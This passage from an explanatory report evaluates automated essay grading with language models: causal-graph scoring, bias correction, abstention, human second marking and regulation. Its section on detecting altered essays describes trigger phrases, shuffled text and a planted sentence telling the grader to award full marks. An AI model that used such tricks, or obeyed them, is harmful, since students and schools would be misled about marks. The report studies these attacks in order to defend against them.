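Other researchers have tried to give the scorer explicit information about structure. Higgins and colleagues scored short answers using a parser, which identifies the grammatical relations in a sentence. In "cows eat the grass", for example, "cows" is the subject of "eat" and "grass" is its object. Adding these relations to a scorer based mainly on vocabulary raised its average weighted kappa from 0.759 to 0.767. Adding four other kinds of feature as well raised it to 0.768.

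The gain is small, but Higgins and colleagues argue that such features also make the score more valid, because students can no longer do as well by listing the right words. They also note that many answers had spelling and grammar mistakes that make parsing difficult. A larger limitation for causal reasoning is that these grammatical relations link words only within a sentence, so they cannot connect "There is no air" with "He hears nothing" if a full stop separates them.

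Another approach looks for whole ideas. Sheikhi Karizaki, Gnesdilow and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can You Articulate that Idea?*, used the tool PyrEval to check middle-school essays for six ideas about the physics of roller coasters. PyrEval splits an essay into clauses, turns each clause into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with clauses from five good essays. Across 159 essays, it was right 89% of the time about whether a student had stated the law of conservation of energy. It was right 67% of the time about the link between height and potential energy, and 65% of the time about the change from potential to kinetic energy on the way down.

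The researchers attribute the difference to wording. Students state the conservation law in much the same way, using words such as "created" and "destroyed" that they seldom need for the other ideas. They explain how height relates to potential and kinetic energy in many ways, but use the same few terms for each relation. The tool also represented "potential" and "kinetic" as quite similar, a serious problem when students must explain that one falls as the other rises. The researchers tried to make the tool represent such words as less similar, but this lowered its accuracy from 80% to 71% on a sample of 39 essays.

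Detecting the separate ideas in an essay does not show whether the student linked them correctly. Psychologists represent a reader's understanding of a scientific text as a causal model, made up of the main concepts and the links between them. In *Machine Learning for Holistic Evaluation of Scientific Essays*, Hughes, Hastings and colleagues (2015) developed a two-phase system to detect causal relations in students' essays on two scientific topics. It was meant to judge how good and complete the causal reasoning was, which a single overall mark does not show.

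Argumentative essays need something similar, since writers often leave out assumptions. *Argument chains as a tool to improve automated scoring* analyzes 471 essays by Grade 5 students, reconstructing each student's reasoning step by step, identifying implicit assumptions, and rating individual statements for acceptability and relevance. Such reconstructions could serve as a standard for an automated grader because they separate what the student wrote from what a reader has to supply.

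More recently, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Grading in Science Education through LLM-Driven Causal Reasoning*, used a language model to draw the causal structure as a graph, in which concepts are points and causal relations are arrows. The model makes one graph from the task, the rubric and some high-scoring answers, and another from the student's answer. The student's graph then gets an alignment score:

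alignment = expected links found in the student's graph / all expected links.

The two chains about the astronauts contain four links. A student who explained the silence fully but left out how the sound passed through the helmets might have two of the four, for a score of 0.5. If the student had swapped cause and effect in both links, neither would match, and the score would be 0. The system reduces the score of answers that closely resemble poor ones and contain few of the expected links. A neural network then combines the result with features of the text, drawing and handwriting to produce the mark.

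The test used 1,427 handwritten answers by elementary-school students, each marked from 0 to 3. One question asked how cutting down forests affects squirrels, and a harder one asked how squirrels might adapt over a million years if their land flooded. The table shows how often each system gave the right mark.

| System | Deforestation | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting | 61.0% | 42.1% |
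| Best system without a causal graph | 76.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o with the causal graph and other features | 81.9% | 61.2% |

On the deforestation question, the best system without a graph was a logistic regression that used only images of the answers. Many students had drawn felled trees and written a short phrase about death, so the regression could do well without causal reasoning. The graph-based system beat it by 5.4 percentage points, and beat the best competitor on the flooding question by 19.1 points. The paper's text gives larger gains of 19.5% and 23.4%, which do not match its table of results.

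When Zhu and colleagues removed only the graph, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 51.0%, more than when they removed the text, the drawing or the handwriting features. This is the best evidence that the graph helped, but it may rest on few answers. All the percentages in this comparison fit a test set of 98 answers, where the difference would be ten answers.

The graph may also have helped because of its size rather than its causal structure. Answers with higher marks tended to have graphs with more points and arrows, and longer answers usually produce larger graphs. Comparing each graph with one of the same size but with shuffled arrows would show whether the causal links mattered or only their number.

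The researchers warn that graphs drawn by language models can be inconsistent, and they suggest having teachers review them. They did not test whether the model finds implicit links as reliably as marked ones. This would be easier to test here than with an ordinary prompted grader, because the evaluator can check the graph as well as the score. The marked and unmarked answers about the astronauts should produce the same arrows, the reversed answer should produce arrows in the opposite direction, and the unconnected answer should produce none.

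## Choosing safeguards and deciding what the mark may be used for

Each of the common safeguards addresses a specific fault. Averaging several runs helps when a grader's marks vary from run to run, but not when it always penalises spelling too heavily, because every run shares that error. A school that picks the wrong safeguard can spend money on human markers or extra runs without fixing the fault it was worried about.

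### Correcting a constant bias

If a grader is consistently too harsh, the evaluator can have people mark a sample of the same essays, calculate the average gap and add it to every machine mark. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, by Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, recommends this as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning. The researchers had five open models mark three large collections of essays. On ELLIPSE, which contains 6,482 essays by learners of English, the marks from the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 1.04 below the human marks for grammar and 1.05 below for conventions, but only 0.12 below for cohesion, on a scale of 1 to 5.

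They also worked out how many human-marked essays it takes to detect such a bias. The procedure starts with five essays and averages the differences between machine mark and human mark (machine minus human). It then draws 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from those five differences and averages each sample. If the middle 95% of these averages lie entirely above or entirely below zero, five essays are enough. Otherwise the procedure adds five more essays and repeats.

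Five essays were enough to detect the average error in Llama's grammar and conventions marks. Detecting it in the cohesion marks took 70 or 85 essays, depending on which part of the collection they came from. For overall marks on ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of American school essays, Llama's average error with a full rubric was only 0.05, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part and 1,460 in the other.

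Detecting bias reliably is harder than these numbers suggest. When all five errors in a sample have the same sign, every resample has that sign too, so the procedure always reports a bias. An unbiased grader, equally likely to err high or low, would make five errors of the same sign about 6% of the time, and each further check at 10, 15 or 20 essays adds another chance of a false alarm. This risk hardly matters for an error as large as Llama's for grammar, but it could matter for a small one.

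Knowing that a bias exists is also different from knowing its size. If b is the average error, v the variance of the errors, and s_h and s_m the standard deviations of the human and machine marks, then

QWK = 1 − (v + b²) / (s_h² + s_m² + b²).

For grammar, Kucia and colleagues report a QWK of 0.20, a bias of −1.04 and standard deviations of 0.69 and 0.54. Solving for v gives 0.39, so the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.63. The 95% margin on the average error would be about ±0.8 with five essays, which is nearly as large as the bias, and about ±0.18 with 50.

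They did not test the correction, but we can estimate with the same formula that setting b to zero would raise the QWK for grammar from 0.20 to about 0.49, ignoring rounding and the ends of the scale. That is a big improvement, but 0.49 is still mediocre. In a third collection, DREsS, the bias in the content marks was only 0.18, and the QWK was 0.39. Removing the bias and stretching the machine's marks to match the human spread would raise it only to about 0.42. The remaining disagreement is about which essays are better, which no constant can correct.

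Adding a constant to every mark also can't change the weight of a feature. On ASAP 2.0, essay length had a correlation of 0.71 with the human marks and 0.47 with Llama's, and this adjustment would change neither figure.

Adding the same correction to every mark can also be wrong for particular groups of students. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that a traditional scorer and language models both differed from human markers on essays by English language learners. The gaps were larger overall for the traditional scorer and subtler for the language models. Suppose a grader is 0.2 marks too harsh on native speakers and 1.1 too harsh on learners, who make up a third of the class. The average error is 0.5. If the school adds 0.5 to every mark, native speakers get 0.3 too much and learners still get 0.6 too little. The sample therefore has to be large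 enough to check each group separately.

The correction also applies only to the prompt and model version used to measure it. Switching from a bare instruction to the full rubric moved Llama's average error on ASAP 2.0 from −0.39 to −0.05. A school that measured the first bias and then added the rubric without updating its correction would add about a third of a mark too much.

### Leaving uncertain answers to people

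An automated grader can also leave uncertain answers unmarked. Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B label each short science answer ten times and accepted a label only if enough of the runs agreed. A person would mark the rest. They varied the required agreement from 55% to 95%, which means from six of the ten runs to all ten. The table shows the results at these two extremes for a scheme with two labels, correct and incorrect, and for one with five. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

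| Labels | Runs that must agree | Answers the model marked | Accuracy on those answers | Wrong labels per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 of 10 | 98.2% | 77.4% | 222 |
| Two | 10 of 10 | 85.6% | 81.1% | 162 |
| Five | 6 of 10 | 92.8% | 59.3% | 378 |
| Five | 10 of 10 | 54.0% | 64.1% | 194 |

Disagreement between runs is a useful warning. With two labels, the stricter rule sent 126 more answers per 1,000 to a person than the looser rule did. The model had been wrong about 60 of those 126, nearly half, compared with 23% of the answers it marked under the looser rule.

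But even when all ten runs agreed, the model's label differed from the human one for 19% of answers. With five labels, people would have had to mark nearly half the answers, and more than a third of the model's remaining labels would still have been wrong. Agreement between runs measures how repeatable a judgement is, so if a grader consistently accepts a long, technical and mistaken explanation, abstaining when runs disagree will never send that answer to a teacher.

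These results come from one model and one collection of answers, and a stronger grader should make fewer unanimous mistakes. The method also makes marking ten times as expensive. A school considering it should look first at how accurately the grader marks the answers it keeps, and then at how many it keeps.

### Detecting altered essays

Detectors flag essays that someone may have written to exploit the scorer, and leave the scorer itself unchanged. Singla and colleagues built two detectors, one for each fault they had found in their neural scorers.

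The first looks for trigger phrases, the few added words that can change almost any essay's mark. Trigger words received about three times as large a share of the mark as ordinary words. The team therefore trained a small network on the sequence of word shares in each essay to detect whether the essay contained a trigger. Its accuracy averaged 94.3% on test phrases that were not in its training data.

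Half the essays in that test contained triggers, which would be very unusual in a real examination. Suppose that 100 essays in 10,000 contain a trigger and that the detector is right 94.3% of the time, both for essays with triggers and for those without. It would correctly flag 94 essays and wrongly flag about 564, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. That is tolerable if a person then reads each flagged essay, but indefensible if flagged essays are simply given a zero.

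The second detector looks for shuffled sentences, ill-fitting synonyms and computer-generated nonsense. It uses a small language model, GPT-2, to estimate the probability of each word given the words before it, and combines the estimates into a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n words. If GPT-2 gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Strange text has a higher value because its words are harder to predict. After learning the usual range from normal essays, the detector recognised at least 98% of shuffled essays and all the BABEL essays on three ASAP questions, and wrongly flagged under 1% of normal ones. It caught only 80% to 83% of essays with substituted synonyms.

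Success in detecting known alterations is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones. The test triggers were new phrases, but they came from the same search as the training triggers. A memorised essay or a sentence telling the grader to award full marks can be fluent, so there is no reason to expect either to have high perplexity. The first detector also requires access to the scorer's internal calculations, which a school using a commercial language model does not have.

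A small pilot with a language-testing company gives a better idea of performance in use. Singla and colleagues asked three experts and 20 potential test-takers to fool the company's scorers. The detectors did well against repetition, invented words, triggers and nonsense, with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of altered essays caught, up to a maximum of 1. For bad grammar and partial repetition of the question, F1 fell to 0.48. The participants' attacks were not entirely new, because they had seen the team's list of alterations.

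The weak results also raise a fairness problem, because a detector tuned to catch more bad grammar or repeated question text would mostly catch honest students. Bad grammar may be an attempt to confuse the scorer, but far more often it comes from a student who is still learning the language. Repeating part of the question is a normal way to begin an answer.

### Marking named features and combining them

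A more thorough remedy is to take the overall mark away from the language model. The model judges a list of named features, and a formula that anyone can inspect turns those judgements into a mark:

mark = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where f₁ to fₙ are the feature scores and w₁ to wₙ their weights.

The Duolingo English Test uses a design of this kind. According to *Inside the Scorer*, which draws on a 2026 report on the test by Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai, Duolingo divides writing ability into parts and measures each with its own features. A feature that comes from a language model can affect the mark only through the part it belongs to, so the company can measure and explain how much each part contributed. Madnani and colleagues argue that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

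Walsh and Ivan use a similar division for their test of teamwork and related skills. Each skill has its own set of features, which are behaviours such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. They fitted the formula to human ratings of 26,571 responses from 910 students. The weights are visible, but they were chosen to best reproduce those ratings, so if the raters gave too much credit to a behaviour, the formula probably gives it too much weight as well.

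This design limits how much one misjudged feature can change the mark. Under the earlier invented rubric, where argument counts for 50% and conventions for 5%, misjudging conventions by three bands would shift the mark by only 0.15, while misjudging argument by two bands would shift it by 1.0. Each error affects the mark in proportion to the criterion's weight, so the design gives least protection on the criteria that matter most, which are usually the hardest to judge.

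Spelling can affect the mark more than its small weight suggests. Suppose misspellings lead the model to lower the argument score by 0.4 of a band for each band it takes off the conventions score. If conventions has a weight of 0.05 and argument a weight of 0.5, the mark falls by 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. That is five times the effect the school intended, even though the formula uses the weights it chose. Asking about each criterion in a separate request should help, since Sunkavalli found that this halved the halo effect. The evaluator still needs to edit the spelling and check that the argument score does not change.

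Causal reasoning raises the same difficulty. A school could add a feature such as "explains that sound needs a medium" to the rubric for the astronaut question and give it most of the weight. But if the model fills in that link when the student left it out, the student still gets the credit. A separate feature does let a teacher see what earned the marks and check it against the answer, which is much harder with a single overall mark.

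Designers may also be tempted to test only what they can mark automatically. *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025) compared the Duolingo test with the TOEFL and concluded that relying on automated questions and scoring limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic English. ETS, which published the report, owns the TOEFL and so has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a test can achieve very well-controlled marks by leaving out long readings and writing that combines several sources.

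### Second marking by people

Human review can correct any of these failures if the right essays reach a person. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a comparison of commercial speech-scoring tools in which the tools' marks correlated at about 0.85 with human marks. But the tools inflated some scores and missed detail, and test providers still sent hard cases to people.

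Hard cases are difficult to identify. Selecting them by the grader's own confidence leaves its confident mistakes hidden. In the two-label experiment, unanimous runs gave the wrong label to 162 of every 1,000 answers. A random sample of the high-confidence answers would expose the problem quickly, because about 19 in every 100 would have the wrong label.

Detecting rarer faults takes larger samples. If a fault affects a share p of answers, a random sample of n answers has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one affected answer. For a fault that affects 2% of answers, that chance is 87% with a sample of 100 and 95% with a sample of 150. If markers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no serious error, the school can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%.

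Having people re-mark a random sample corrects only the marks in that sample, but it shows whether the other marks are reliable enough to keep. The school therefore has to decide beforehand what error rate would make it re-mark everything. Sending people the answers the automated scorer is uncertain about is a more efficient way to correct individual marks. The two methods work well together, but a school with enough staff for only one should probably start with the random sample, because without it nobody knows how accurate the remaining marks are.

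The second marker should not see the machine's mark before giving their own. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of volunteers and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. The effect on marking may well be smaller, because a trained marker with a rubric has much better information than those volunteers had, but a machine's mark also looks far more relevant than a number on a wheel, which could make the effect larger.

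A school can measure how strongly its markers anchor on machine marks by showing them the machine's marks for old essays, with one point secretly added to a random half. If the human marks for that half are 0.3 higher on average, the markers are moving about a third of the way towards the marks they see. Agreement between person and machine would then be partly a result of showing markers the machine's mark, and useless as evidence that the machine is right. Having markers enter their own mark before they see the machine's avoids the problem with almost no extra work.

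### Problems in state tests

Singla and colleagues cite press reports from 2018 and 2019 that Utah's scoring system gave students lower marks for using keywords relevant to the question and higher marks for including unrelated material. If the reports are right, the system was responding to the wrong features, and averaging marks or applying a constant correction would not have helped. But these were complaints without controlled edits, so they don't show how often this happened.

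The 2026 re-marking in Texas, which raised thousands of scores, shows that appeals are useful but limited. Schools and families ask for a re-mark when a score looks too low, so appeals rarely reveal marks that are too high. They also depend on someone having the time and knowledge to ask. Appeals therefore cannot replace a random sample, and a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the marks are right.

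Other errors come from the software around the grader. A system might cut off the end of an essay, attach the rubric for another question, or lose a file and record a zero. The reported error in Massachusetts's 2025 state tests, the MCAS, seems to be of this kind. The testing contractor blamed a temporary technical problem, which was discovered after a teacher thought some of her students' preliminary marks looked wrong.

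Software faults and badly weighted features need different remedies. Once engineers fix a software fault, the same grader can re-mark the affected essays, but a grader with badly weighted features would give the same poor marks again. A better check for software faults is to send a fixed set of already marked essays through the whole system before every release and during live marking, because editing essays in a laboratory will not reveal a fault that starts later. The release or live marking should stop if the marks for the fixed set change or the number of zeros suddenly rises.

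### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, even when the results only guide a student's further learning. A tool that gives feedback on practice essays may therefore fall under the same rules as one that marks examinations. Developers will have to manage the risks of these systems and design them for human oversight. The people overseeing them must be able to override a result and must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on the machine. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply to educational systems from 2 December 2027. The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in some decisions that seriously affect them, but this does not include a right to have a person mark the work again.

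In its 2024 policy on AI, Ofqual, the examinations regulator for England, ruled out using AI as the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates. A person must therefore be involved, but the rule leaves open how. Someone who glances at the machine's mark and confirms it may satisfy a rule about human involvement while adding very little protection against error.

Using a scorer routinely does not replace testing it. LanguageCert, which runs English examinations, says the operational evidence for its automated writing scorer is a foundation for later studies of precision and fairness and does not replace them. The table below lists what a cautious institution could ask for at three levels of consequence. It is stricter than current practice in Texas, and in places stricter than the law.

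| Use of the mark | Evidence required | Human role | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Repeated runs on the same work; a comparison with about 50 human marks; a few edits to spelling and to the main argument | A teacher samples the feedback, and students know that the mark is approximate | Students can ask the teacher, and the mark does not count towards a grade |
| Course marks | All of the above, using the course's own essays and rubric; checks for different groups of students; measured weights for each criterion; causal tests where the rubric rewards explanation | The teacher sets the final mark, reads every uncertain, flagged or borderline response, and marks a random sample without seeing the machine's marks | A free re-mark by a person who has not seen the first mark |
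| High-stakes tests | All of the above, checked by an independent body; attempts to cheat by people who have not seen the known tricks; a full check after every change of model, prompt or software | A trained person marks every response independently, and another person settles large disagreements | A formal re-mark by a new person, with reasons, and a review of everyone else affected if it reveals a shared fault |
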